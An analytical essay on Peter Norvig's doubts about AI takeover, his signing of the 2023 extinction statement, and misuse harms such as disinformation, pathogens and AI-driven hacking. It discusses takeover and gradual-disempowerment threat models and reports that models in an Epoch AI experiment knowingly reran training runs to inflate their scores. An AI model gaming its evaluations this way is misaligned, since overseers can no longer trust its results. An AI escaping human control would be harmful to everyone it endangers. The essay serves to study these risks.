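# Peter Norvig on AI takeover and extinction: his interview remarks, his reasons, and how they compare with Stuart Russell's

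## What Norvig has said about takeover, and the extinction statement he signed

Peter Norvig is an American computer scientist best known for *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook he wrote with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. It first appeared in 1995, and more than 1,500 universities in 135 countries have used it. According to his own career summary, Norvig headed the computational sciences division at NASA's Ames Research Center from 1998 to 2001, then moved to Google, where he worked on search quality and machine learning and became director of research. Since 2021 he has also been a Distinguished Education Fellow at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). According to Stanford HAI's *Peter Norvig*, 160,000 students signed up for an AI class he co-taught, and the class helped start the trend for large free online courses.

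In interviews, Norvig has said that he expects AI to do real harm but doubts stories in which it escapes human control. He has also signed a public statement that treats human extinction from AI as a serious risk. Judging whether these positions are consistent requires distinguishing three ideas.

A takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over events against the will of the people who run them. Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans, by whatever route. Misuse is harm done by people who use AI for their own bad ends, and most of it, such as fraud or faked news, is far less severe than takeover or extinction. A takeover might not cause extinction, since an AI system could seize control and leave everybody alive. Misuse could also cause extinction without a takeover. For example, a chatbot might do as a terrorist asked and help design a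 pathogen that killed everyone. So someone can think a takeover very unlikely and still put extinction risk well above zero.

### His remarks up to 2025

Lex Fridman interviewed Norvig for about an hour in *Peter Norvig*, a 2019 episode of his podcast on artificial intelligence, about three years before ChatGPT was released. They spent a little over two minutes on future threats from AI and far more time on the textbook, programming and teaching.

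A forum user who had spoken with Norvig at a conference in 2012 recalled him as thinking that good outcomes from AGI (artificial general intelligence) could be pretty hard to get, but that AGI was probably a few centuries away. The user said this recollection might be wrong, and it is weak evidence. If it is right, Norvig was calm in 2012 more because he thought AGI was far off than because he was confident it would be safe.

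In 2023 Norvig gave an interview devoted to safety, *AI Safety in Generative AI with Peter Norvig*, a webinar hosted by Fiddler, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI models. He called safety "really crucial" and said it should be part of everything a developer does. At the end the host passed on an audience question about how humans control AI. Norvig said he would broaden it to how we control malicious uses of technology in general, then talked about fire and about fast vehicles, which people can crash into things. This is a reasonable answer about misuse, but it doesn't address takeover, where the danger is that the system acts against the people running it, which stopping criminals would not prevent.

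The same habit shows in what he said there about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. He was "of two minds" about them. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch what customers do, block a particular attack or "shut the whole thing down", but nobody can do this once the model is public. So he wanted an off switch as a guard against customers. He did not discuss whether a capable model might itself resist being switched off.

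He also told Fiddler that he had joined an AI safety group at Underwriters Laboratories, a private body that tests products. He liked the precedent it had set with electricity, which he said was an earlier technology that was supposedly going to kill everybody. By his account, the laboratory calmed the public by inspecting toasters and putting a stamp on the ones that passed. He told the story again in 2025. It suggests that he hears talk of AI killing everyone as a public scare that good engineering and a trusted label can settle. But the comparison favors the optimist, because a faulty toaster kills at most a household and inspectors can learn from it before the next one ships, while nobody would be left to learn from an extinction.

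In a talk to business executives later in 2023, Norvig spoke of human control, but as a feature of good product design. Northeastern University's *Peter Norvig Redefines AI Success with Call For Human-Centered Solutions* (2023) reported on 7 November that he wanted AI that "gives appropriate control to humans" and augments people instead of replacing them. He also said that in the textbook's 1995 first edition, he and Russell had told students that a professor or a boss would tell them what to maximise, and that the book would show them how. "That was the wrong approach", he said, because working out what to aim for is the hard part.

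That admission resembles Russell's worry about machines that pursue a badly chosen objective. Norvig's example, however, was COMPAS, a program that estimates for judges how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its makers concentrated on accuracy, but the news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants were twice as likely as white ones to get a higher-risk label and not go on to reoffend. In this example, the wrong objective led to unfair treatment by a system that stayed entirely under its owners' control. Nothing in the university's account of the talk concerns takeover or extinction.

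The notes for Norvig's January 2024 interview on the podcast AI and You list "his feelings about the calls for slowdown in model development" among the topics, along with general intelligence in language models, but do not record whether he favoured a slowdown. In Stanford HAI's *OpenAI Fast-Tracks AI Agents. How Do We Balance Benefits With Risks?*, he proposed limits on the budget, transaction times and capabilities of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, so that they "operate safely within defined boundaries". These limits apply to the AI itself, so a spending cap would bind an agent whether its user is malicious or the agent has gone wrong, provided the agent cannot get round the cap.

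His fullest recent account is Digital Disruption's *AGI Is Here*, an hour-long interview with Geoff Nielson released on 17 November 2025. Nielson suggested that Norvig was gently optimistic compared with some of his peers, such as Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer and Turing Award winner, whose position Nielson summed up as "we're completely screwed here". Norvig replied, "I think so", and added that there are "real dangers" and that "bad things are going to happen", but that listeners should expect the good to outweigh the bad overall.

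Norvig said only that Hinton has his own set of concerns. He placed another person further out "on the danger side", whose name the automatic transcript gives as "Elliot Koski". This is almost certainly Eliezer Yudkowsky, the researcher who argues that AI much smarter than people would very probably kill everyone. So Norvig sees a range of opinion, with himself towards the calm end, Hinton well towards alarm and Yudkowsky beyond Hinton. He gave no numbers. The line about being completely screwed was Nielson's paraphrase of Hinton, and Norvig neither endorsed nor disputed it.

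On Digital Disruption, Nielson also asked Norvig which risks were more and less realistic "in the next handful of years". Norvig named misinformation, bad actors with more powerful tools, and income inequality, but not takeover. The omission is weak evidence about his longer-term view, because the question covered only the near future and someone who expected a takeover in 2040 could have given the same answers. Elsewhere in the interview, he did reject one commonly discussed route to takeover, the hard takeoff, in which a system improves itself so fast that it leaves everyone else behind.

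Norvig did mention mass death, as a result of misuse. His example of a request that a chatbot should refuse was how to make "a pathogen that will kill a billion people". He took some comfort from research by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and others suggesting that the crucial knowledge is not available for a model to repeat. But he could "easily imagine" a later model that lacked the answer and offered ideas to try from its general knowledge of biochemistry. He also mentioned a meeting where economists and AI researchers were polled on GDP some twenty years ahead. The median answer was about 10%, and the range ran from 1,000% to "the complete destruction of civilization". Norvig commented that the error bars were wide. He did not call those who gave the lowest answers foolish or offer a forecast of his own.

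Norvig said in the interview that the robots are now "only going to steal your job" and are not going to kill you. He was describing a change in press coverage rather than making his own forecast. Three years earlier, by his account, every article on AI was illustrated with a red-eyed Terminator, and the press had since moved on to unemployment. But he was answering a question about which kinds of hype to ignore, so he probably does consider the killer-robot pictures hype.

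If the forum user correctly remembered Norvig saying in 2012 that AGI was a few centuries away, his view has shifted a great deal, even allowing for the loose definition of AGI he has since used. He told Digital Disruption that the progress of the previous few years had been "certainly unanticipated by me", and he stood by an article he had written with the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas, which argued that AGI is already here. They meant only that programs had become general around 2022, despite their flaws, which is a much lower bar than matching people at nearly everything.

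### The statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, announced its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a priority worldwide, alongside other dangers to entire societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. Norvig signed it as "Education Fellow, Stanford University". Hinton's name is first on the list, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed.

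The signature is almost certainly Norvig's. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers said they had verified signatories by email or personal contact. They also highlighted that Russell and Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, had both signed, and named them together just below the chief executives.

Signing the one-sentence statement committed a person to less than the publicity around it suggested. The press release was headlined "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which compares the size of the two dangers, while the statement compares only the priority they deserve. It gives no probability or date and does not call for a pause or a law. The Center for AI Safety kept it short to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks and to show how many experts take some of them seriously. Someone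 who thought human extinction from AI was improbable could honestly have signed it, but someone who thought it was pure fiction could not.

The statement also doesn't specify how extinction would happen. Yudkowsky's followers can read it as a warning about machines that escape control, while a biologist can read it as one about engineered viruses. Norvig could have signed it with engineered viruses in mind, without believing in takeover.

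The expected number of deaths from a risk is its probability multiplied by the number of people it would kill. If AI had a 1% chance of causing extinction, the expected toll among the roughly eight billion people alive would be 80 million, about as many as died in the Second World War. The 1% is only an illustration, and Norvig does not seem to have published an estimate of his own. Someone who put the risk at 1% would think survival 99% likely and might well describe himself as unworried. He could still want governments to treat the risk as they treat pandemics, much as people insure a house that they do not expect to burn down. Reducing the chance from 1% to 0.9% would save eight million lives in expectation.

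The weakness of this reasoning is that a large enough loss multiplied by almost any probability, however small, gives an alarming result, and an argument that works for every imaginable catastrophe can't help anyone rank them. The argument is useful only if there is reason to take the probability seriously and some prospect that effort would lower it. By signing, Norvig implied that he thought AI met both conditions.

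Another possibility is that he became more concerned in the years before he signed, as many researchers did when language models improved. Neither Fiddler's host nor Nielson asked him about the signature, so we can only infer his reasons. His own words best support the misuse reading. He told Fiddler that the real new threat would be a model that pieces together hard-to-find information "in order to do something disruptive", and two years later he gave the example of a pathogen with a billion victims.

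## Why he doubts a takeover

Norvig gives his reasons for doubting a takeover in a 2015 essay, a 2023 essay and several interviews, but he does not seem to have written a full case against it. Most of his reasons are objections to one scenario, in which an AI improves itself too quickly for anyone to react.

### The leap that leaves everyone behind

On Digital Disruption, Norvig described the hard takeoff he rejects as a scenario in which one team "figures out the magic" and its model doubles in ability in a week, then in a day, then in an hour. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion".

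A hard takeoff of this kind needs a feedback loop in which an AI system does the work of AI researchers and builds a better system, which does the research faster and builds a better one still. Whether this leads to an explosion in ability depends on how the time per doubling changes. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, the total time is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, which never reaches two, so in theory ability grows without limit within two years. If every doubling takes a year, growth is exponential but there is no explosion. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so an explosion happens only if each gain in ability speeds up research more than the growing difficulty slows it down.

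Taken literally, Norvig's version of a hard takeoff is extreme. If doubling times went from a week to a day to an hour, one doubling would make research seven times faster and the next would make it 24 times faster. But a takeover doesn't require such abrupt acceleration. If doubling times shortened from a year to a month, governments would still have very little time to respond, even though this would not be a hard takeoff in his sense.

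Norvig supported his view by noting that the leading groups had so far stayed about level, and he expected that to continue. This is a reasonable argument, because whichever lab got the loop going first would probably have competitors only a few months behind. But a lead of a few months matters more when progress speeds up. If research ran ten times faster, a three-month head start would equal thirty months of progress at the old pace. Norvig was also answering a question about whether one company would win the whole market. Companies could stay level with one another and still all lose control of the systems they had built.

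Researchers have begun to test whether AI can do AI research alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave 3,000 hours of GPU time each to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and asked them to invent a better way of training a model. Epoch AI compared their results with those of a recent human-designed method that neither had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5 gained almost nothing. Newer models that seemed to have memorised the paper on the human method still fell short of the method's results, which suggests that carrying out an idea is a bottleneck as well as having one.

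This result favours Norvig, since a loop with no people in it can't get far while AI does research this badly, though one that includes people may already have started. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks that Anthropic has been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

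The estimate is shaky because it runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. Judgment seems to be a particular weakness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful.

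The METR finding weakens the argument from parity. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included. Labs may therefore be less evenly matched than they look to the public.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated what it would take to double the pace of AI progress. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. In her model, progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. If each had supplied half of the earlier progress and computing power kept growing as before, algorithmic progress would have to triple for the total to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power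 for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range was four to nine times the labour, and after allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she settled on a very uncertain guess of ten times.

Cotra's calculations partly support Norvig. If ten times the labour only doubles the pace, doublings in a day or an hour look very unlikely. But she also thinks the gains could compound, and what she calls a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Nobody can rule this out with much confidence. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, warned that the debate over an intelligence explosion rests on less reliable data and assumptions than most people realise.

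Scores on a single test can rise very fast without a hard takeoff. When ARC Prize launched its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%. In November, ARC Prize verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and 70.3% on the standard one. Eight months is far longer than Norvig's week, and one benchmark doesn't measure the ability to do research. Still, a regulator relying on the March scores would have had a badly outdated view of AI by November.

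### Limits on what intelligence can do

Norvig (2015), in *Ask Not Can Machines Think*, made a different criticism of Good's argument. He thought it treated intelligence as a "monolithic superpower", when the smartest person is not always the most successful. He had recently spent an hour reading and thinking about the Middle East without finding a solution, and he was pretty sure that a mind running a thousand times faster would have failed too. He also wrote that complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, describes a wide class of problems that no amount of cleverness can solve, because there would never be enough computing power.

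The Middle East is a poor test because a settlement there needs many hostile parties to agree, whereas seizing power does not. An AI would only have to be much better than people at a few things where greater ability clearly helps, such as breaking into computers, persuading people and planning. With a thousandfold speed-up, it could do a year's thinking in under nine hours. The point about complexity theory is true, but humans came to dominate other animals without solving any of the problems that theory describes as hard.

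Norvig's argument is stronger against the feedback loop than against takeover itself. AI research depends on experiments, which take time and computing power however clever the researcher is.

### Changes people get used to

Norvig also thinks that AI will improve gradually and that people will adjust. His favourite comparison is the smartphone. He told Digital Disruption that if people had gone in a single day from driving to the library to carrying all the world's information in a pocket, they would have called it an incredible singularity, but because the change took years, they just got used to it. Similarly, he said that on a chart of US GDP over the past hundred years, only the Great Depression and the Second World War stand out, and the arrival of personal computers in offices does not show.

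Norvig had tried to check whether the present was special. In *Singularity is in the eye of the beholder*, a 2020 episode of the podcast Gradient Dissent, he described searching several decades of machine learning papers for phrases such as "unlike other systems" and sorting by hand the breakthroughs researchers claimed. He found many of the same ones twenty years earlier. He also said that exponential curves look dramatic on ordinary paper but are straight lines on log paper, where each step up the page multiplies the value by the same amount, and no moment looks special.

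The strongest form of this argument is that gradual progress gives people time to learn. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, people can find and fix its faults before the next one arrives, and they never face a system wholly unlike those they already know how to manage.

But a straight line on log paper still goes up, and if it continues it will pass human ability at some point. When the podcast's host raised this, Norvig said he could see the argument "eventually", and that being older than the host he didn't have to predict as far ahead. He also said he was "very confused" about his predictions. He would bet against one forecaster, whose name is inaudible on the recording, but he said that person had probably predicted better than he had, so perhaps he should bet the other way. If METR's estimate is right, the line has also become steeper since then, at least at Anthropic.

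Norvig's economic evidence is also weaker than it looks. He acknowledged on Digital Disruption that AI might have an effect like that of earlier technology on China, which adopted decades' worth at once and grew about 10% a year. The median answer in the GDP poll he recalled was also about 10%. He didn't say whether this was a yearly rate, but it almost certainly was, since 10% in total over twenty years would be close to stagnation. An economy growing 10% a year becomes almost seven times as large in twenty years, compared with about 1.6 times at 2.5%. So the typical person at that meeting expected growth that would be very easy to see on Norvig's chart.

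More importantly, people can get used to a change without controlling it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argued that people could lose their influence over society without any single leap in AI ability or any hostile AI. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. Each handover of these roles to AI may look sensible, because anyone who refuses falls behind competitors, but it also gives institutions a little less reason to do what people want. By the time people object, they may be unable to reverse these changes, and Kulveit and colleagues think this could be an existential catastrophe.

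The people running the AI systems would agree to every step, so this would not be a takeover at first. It would become one if they later wanted control back and couldn't get it. The early stages would closely resemble the spread of smartphones, which most owners adopted willingly and many would now struggle to manage without.

Scenarios in which people lose power gradually have their own weakness. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume AI progress will continue without interruption while this happens. That is a strong assumption, because people who are losing their jobs can vote and strike long before they lose all influence. Norvig expects them to be angry. He told Digital Disruption that the move off the farms took generations, while the changes at work now come over months or years and may be too fast for people to adapt to.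 This is hard to reconcile with his claim that people will simply get used to AI, but it is a reason to expect resistance. Gradual change lowers the risk of losing control if people use the extra time to keep it.

### AGI that has already arrived

Norvig rejects the idea that there will be a moment when AGI arrives. In October 2023, he and Agüera y Arcas argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, an essay in the magazine Noema, that the most important parts of AGI already existed. Chatbots could discuss almost any topic, perform many kinds of tasks, handle images as well as text and work in dozens of languages. They could also pick up a new task from a description or a few examples, without further training.

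The essay compared these models with ENIAC, a computer completed in 1945. ENIAC could follow instructions in sequence, repeat them in loops and choose between them based on a condition, so it could be programmed for many jobs that earlier machines could not do. Norvig told Digital Disruption that such machines were "100% general" but terrible computers by today's standards.

The essay is not about takeover, and it accepts that AGI poses significant risks. But it weakens the many takeover scenarios that treat AGI as the dangerous threshold, because by its account the world crossed that threshold around 2022 without a takeover.

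The comparison with ENIAC gives little reason for comfort. Somebody in 1946 could have truthfully said that general-purpose computing had arrived and that life was going on much as before, but that would not have helped anyone predict what computers would do once they were millions of times faster. The danger of a takeover depends on how good a system is at things like planning and hacking, and a system can be general while being bad at both. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves set superintelligence apart as "a whole other project".

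The comparison also fails in one respect. Computers are general in an exact sense, because any general-purpose computer can compute whatever any other can, given enough time and memory. Nothing similar holds for language models. The essay describes general intelligence as a scorecard with many dimensions, and models still score unevenly across them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own work tasks, and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. Later models may therefore have abilities that today's models lack altogether, so experience with today's models can't settle how safe later ones will be.

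Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, denied that AGI had arrived. Whether he or Norvig was right hardly matters for the question of takeover. If Marcus was right, nobody had yet learned whether reaching AGI was safe. If AGI had already arrived, as Norvig held, the threshold for it was too low to be where the danger begins. The early models do show that generality alone is not enough to make a machine seize power.

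The essay takes a better argument against sudden danger from the researchers Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo. If a test consists only of sums with five-digit numbers, small models get every sum wrong and models beyond a certain size get most of them right, so the skill seems to appear suddenly. If the test also includes easier sums and gives partial credit for each correct digit, scores rise smoothly with model size. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig concluded that fears of superintelligent abilities suddenly emerging are doubtful.

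However, many real tasks, such as breaking into a bank's computers, either succeed or fail, with no partial credit. An AI whose skill rises smoothly could go from almost never succeeding at such a task to usually succeeding within a version or two. Only people who were measuring the underlying skill would have warning.

### Electricity and other fears that passed

Norvig's remaining reason is historical, and his main example is electricity. He told Digital Disruption that manufacturers submitted their products to Underwriters Laboratories for testing because shoppers trusted its sticker, though no law required it. He thinks a similar non-profit might set rules faster than a government can. He also finds it encouraging that people have talked about AI safety from the start, whereas nobody foresaw all the effects of the combustion engine and the technology industry foresaw the problems of social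 media poorly.

The obvious objection is that a toaster doesn't pursue goals. It works the same way on the test bench as in the kitchen, and inspecting one shows what the next thousand will be like. An AI system with a goal may find ways of reaching it that its makers never considered, which could include doing well on the inspection. In a small example from Owen and Bye, both models in Epoch AI's experiment reran near-identical training runs until chance gave them a better score, even though the transcripts show they recognised that this would falsely inflate their results.

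Norvig has made parts of this objection himself. In 2015 he wrote that programs that learn can make new mistakes that are harder to predict, although he still insisted that computers are tools. By 2023 he and Agüera y Arcas thought a general system was harder to classify as a mere tool. They described an AI that could set up and run an online business by itself, and wrote that it "no longer seems much like a screwdriver".

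The sticker also worked because the people buying a toaster were the ones it could electrocute, so they had good reason to pay for a safe one. An AI that escaped control would endanger billions of people who had never bought it, so its buyers would have much less reason to insist on safety. In this respect AI is more like the pandemics and nuclear weapons mentioned in the statement Norvig signed, which nobody expects consumer labels to control.

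In his 2015 essay, he made a broader version of the historical argument. He granted that nobody knows how to build large AI systems safely, but said the same is true of other large systems. The combustion engine served people well but also led to pollution and a million deaths a year. He accepted that an AI given the wrong aims will produce the wrong results, but said people make this mistake everywhere. The framers of the US Constitution made an error in specifying what they wanted, and by his count, correcting it with the 13th Amendment, which abolished slavery, took over 600,000 lives. He concluded that "adding AI to the mix doesn't fundamentally change things".

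This is a fair reminder that AI is not the only dangerous thing people build, but his examples are not very reassuring. The Constitution was badly specified in allowing slavery, and powerful slaveholders who profited from it fought a war to prevent its correction. The correction succeeded because the people who wanted it were strong enough to win, and people might not be strong enough to win against an AI much more capable than they are.

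Norvig himself cautioned in 2019 about survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted long enough to be counted. Anyone who looks back at past technologies will find that none killed everybody, however dangerous they were, because otherwise nobody would be alive to look. So the fact that people survived electricity and nuclear weapons is only weak evidence that they will survive AI. It is still some evidence, because a very dangerous technology would probably cause smaller disasters first, which people can count and learn from.

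## The harms he puts first

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes research on emerging technologies, published undated notes from a question session with Norvig. According to the institute's summary, he thought the unintended effects of AI were a critical problem but robots taking over the world was not. His later interviews are mostly about such everyday harms, and for each one he tends to ask how much AI adds to what people could already do. Speaking to Fiddler about malicious uses in general, he said that "maybe it makes it a little bit easier".

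The question is sensible because people who blame AI for an old problem will probably choose the wrong remedy. But the answer can go out of date as models improve. Even a little extra help can do a lot of damage if it reaches many people or contributes to a severe enough harm.

### Misinformation

Norvig told Digital Disruption that he worries about misinformation but doesn't expect AI to change it fundamentally, because cheap workers can already produce as much of it as anyone wants, and building the networks that spread it is harder. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence campaigns for OpenAI, made a similar point in 2024. According to LAist, he thought AI gave these campaigns more volume and better translations but did not help them reach people in a credible way. OpenAI reported a similar finding in February 2026 about a Russian network that had used ChatGPT to draft and translate posts.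 According to Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks*, its impact depended more on the reach and coordination of the accounts than on AI-written text.

The best test so far is probably OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, an October 2026 report on one Iranian and one Russian campaign. The Iranian operators generated batches of social media comments, which drew relatively few likes, views or replies, as Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. They did better with seven invented journalists. About a dozen outlets ran nearly 100 articles under those names, and one had almost two million Facebook followers.

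The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Its local staff apparently did not know who employed them. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and to write scripts for audio recordings. Some of their false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

The Russians hardly needed AI for their widest-reaching trick. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), they said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. After a Polish news report about one event, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on people who said they supported Bandera. The operators seem to have used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their bosses, and AI-made fakes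 were a minority of their work.

So far this supports Norvig, but the Iranian articles are harder for him to explain. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that AI was valuable to the Iranians "above and beyond just being a shortcut", because it gave them prose authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thought a similar operation would have struggled with this a few years earlier. An editor who gets a clumsy article from a stranger will usually reject it, so better writing can solve part of the distribution problem. However, one of the fake authors posted in a section of the American site Daily Kos that anybody can join and that staff do not review before publication.

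OpenAI's evidence is also biased in Norvig's favour. The company can describe only the campaigns it catches, and the Russians helped it catch them by writing their internal memos on its service. A more careful campaign that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would not appear in OpenAI's reports. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in finding that its product added little.

### Powerful tools for small groups

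To illustrate the risk of misuse, Norvig told Digital Disruption that fifty years ago anyone who wanted to impose their will on others needed something like an aircraft carrier group, but today a much cheaper set of drones can be as effective. He sees AI as adding to a trend in which technology lets smaller groups carry out more attacks.

He had been calmer in 2023, when he told Fiddler that he didn't understand the fuss about tricking a chatbot into explaining how to build a bomb, since typing the question into a search engine was a lot easier. He compared chatbot safeguards to the "cheesy little locks" on front doors, which keep out casual intruders but which a professional thief can open in a second. Someone determined to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, would manage it anyway.

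The safeguards may matter more than he implied. Suppose 1,000 people in the world want to kill as many others as possible, and one in 10,000 such people has the skill to do it with a pathogen. The expected number of capable attackers is then 0.1. If a chatbot raised the proportion to one in 100, the expected number would be ten. These numbers are invented, but they show how a tool that teaches experts nothing can still be very dangerous, because it lets more people do what experts do. Safeguards that stop only amateurs would prevent most of that increase.

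By 2025 he could imagine a model working out how to make a pathogen, though research by Anthropic and others had partly reassured him. But in May 2025, some six months before the interview came out, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July. The International AI Safety Report, which independent experts write with the backing of about thirty governments, noted in its 2026 edition that several developers had added safeguards for this reason.

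Failing to rule something out does not show that it happens. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and a chatbot can only give advice about these. But the companies' position is closer to the worry Norvig called easy to imagine than to the research he found reassuring.

Fraud is a more ordinary case where his reasoning about misinformation doesn't apply. A romance scammer has to keep up a long conversation with each victim, so labour does limit the number of victims. Digital Watch described a Cambodian operation that used chatbots alongside human operators to keep such conversations going with young men in Indonesia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another Cambodian group that used ChatGPT to run investment, romance and gambling scams and to impersonate the police. These are old crimes, but AI probably lets the same staff work on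 more victims at once.

### Open-weight models

Norvig changed his mind most clearly about open-weight models. In 2023 he suspected that companies that called their models too dangerous to release were partly seeking publicity, since refusing people something makes them want it more. Even so, he preferred access that the maker could monitor.

He also saw that commercial pressure pushed the other way. On the unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 296*, he recalled that Sun Microsystems, where he had worked, had its own version of the Unix operating system but could not compete with the community of programmers who built Linux, the free alternative. He expected AI companies that tried to work alone to fall behind in the same way.

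By 2025 Norvig had given up on holding open models back. He told Digital Disruption that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had once firmly opposed them because of the threat from bad actors, but had since decided it was too late. Schmidt reasoned that bad actors could now create such models themselves, so everyone else might as well have the benefits. "I think that's right", Norvig said, adding that there was nothing anyone could do about it now.

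He is right about models that are already public, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. But companies decide whether to release each new model, and keeping a more capable one on their own servers still delays its misuse. Schmidt's argument also applies much better to governments than to the small groups Norvig worries about. A hostile state might train a leading model of its own, but a terrorist cell could not afford to and would have to wait until somebody published one.

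### Cybersecurity

Norvig told Digital Disruption that attackers succeed because "we build software that's just full of holes". The industry chose to move fast and accept the losses. Modern systems are too complex for a person to understand fully, but an AI might read a million lines of code, list the holes and explain how to fix them. He said he was not an expert, but the experts he talked to felt that AI might be a better tool for defenders than for attackers.

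When the interview came out, there was little sign that AI had made attackers much more capable. The month before, OpenAI had reported that it saw no evidence of its models giving attackers new offensive capabilities (IT Brew, 2025). SiliconANGLE reported that attackers were adding AI to their existing tools instead of building new methods around it (*OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI*, 2025).

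This changed within months. The newsletter writer foxphilip says in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the International AI Safety Report treated cyber risk from AI as largely hypothetical in 2025 but discussed real incidents in 2026, including partly autonomous attacks by state-level actors. Then, in April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It considered the model so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected organisations, to let them secure their software.

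In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on the model. It distinguished finding a software flaw from exploiting it, which means working out the exact inputs that turn the flaw into a break-in. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months.

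The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so some of the rise may reflect more searching rather than a better model. AISLE, a startup, said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased.

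Some of this evidence is what Norvig hoped for. Palo Alto Networks, a security company with access to Mythos Preview, claimed that the latest models had done the equivalent of a year's testing for weaknesses in under three weeks. The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had reportedly already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The maintainers concluded that Mythos was no better than earlier tools, and they may be right. But the result also fits Norvig's idea that defenders can find and fix most of the holes, at least in some of the world's most carefully checked code.

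In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. According to Quinn, the model could find and exploit flaws in vulnerable networks much faster than a person, but the institute could not tell whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. So good defences may still work, and the difficulty is getting them to everyone.

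Defenders have to fix a flaw and install the fix on every machine, because an attacker needs only one that was missed. Epoch AI thought that if Mythos-level abilities became widely available, organisations would need to patch much faster to prevent a big rise in successful attacks. But rushed patching can cause outages. Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reported that AI had helped uncover sweeping flaws in PHP, a language that runs websites around the world, and that the urgent updates had led to some limited outages. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, blamed this patching when discussing an outage at the National Security Agency, though the agency had mentioned only routine maintenance.

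The outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the aviation authority in the same week are much weaker evidence. The government and the companies said there was no sign that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

Norvig's optimism therefore looks reasonable for organisations with good security teams, but doubtful for a small clinic or a town council running old software. It also partly depends on the monitored access he has given up on. Defenders got Mythos Preview first because Anthropic controlled access to it. If Anthropic had released the model's parameters in April, attackers would have had it on the same day as defenders.

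### Inequality and jobs

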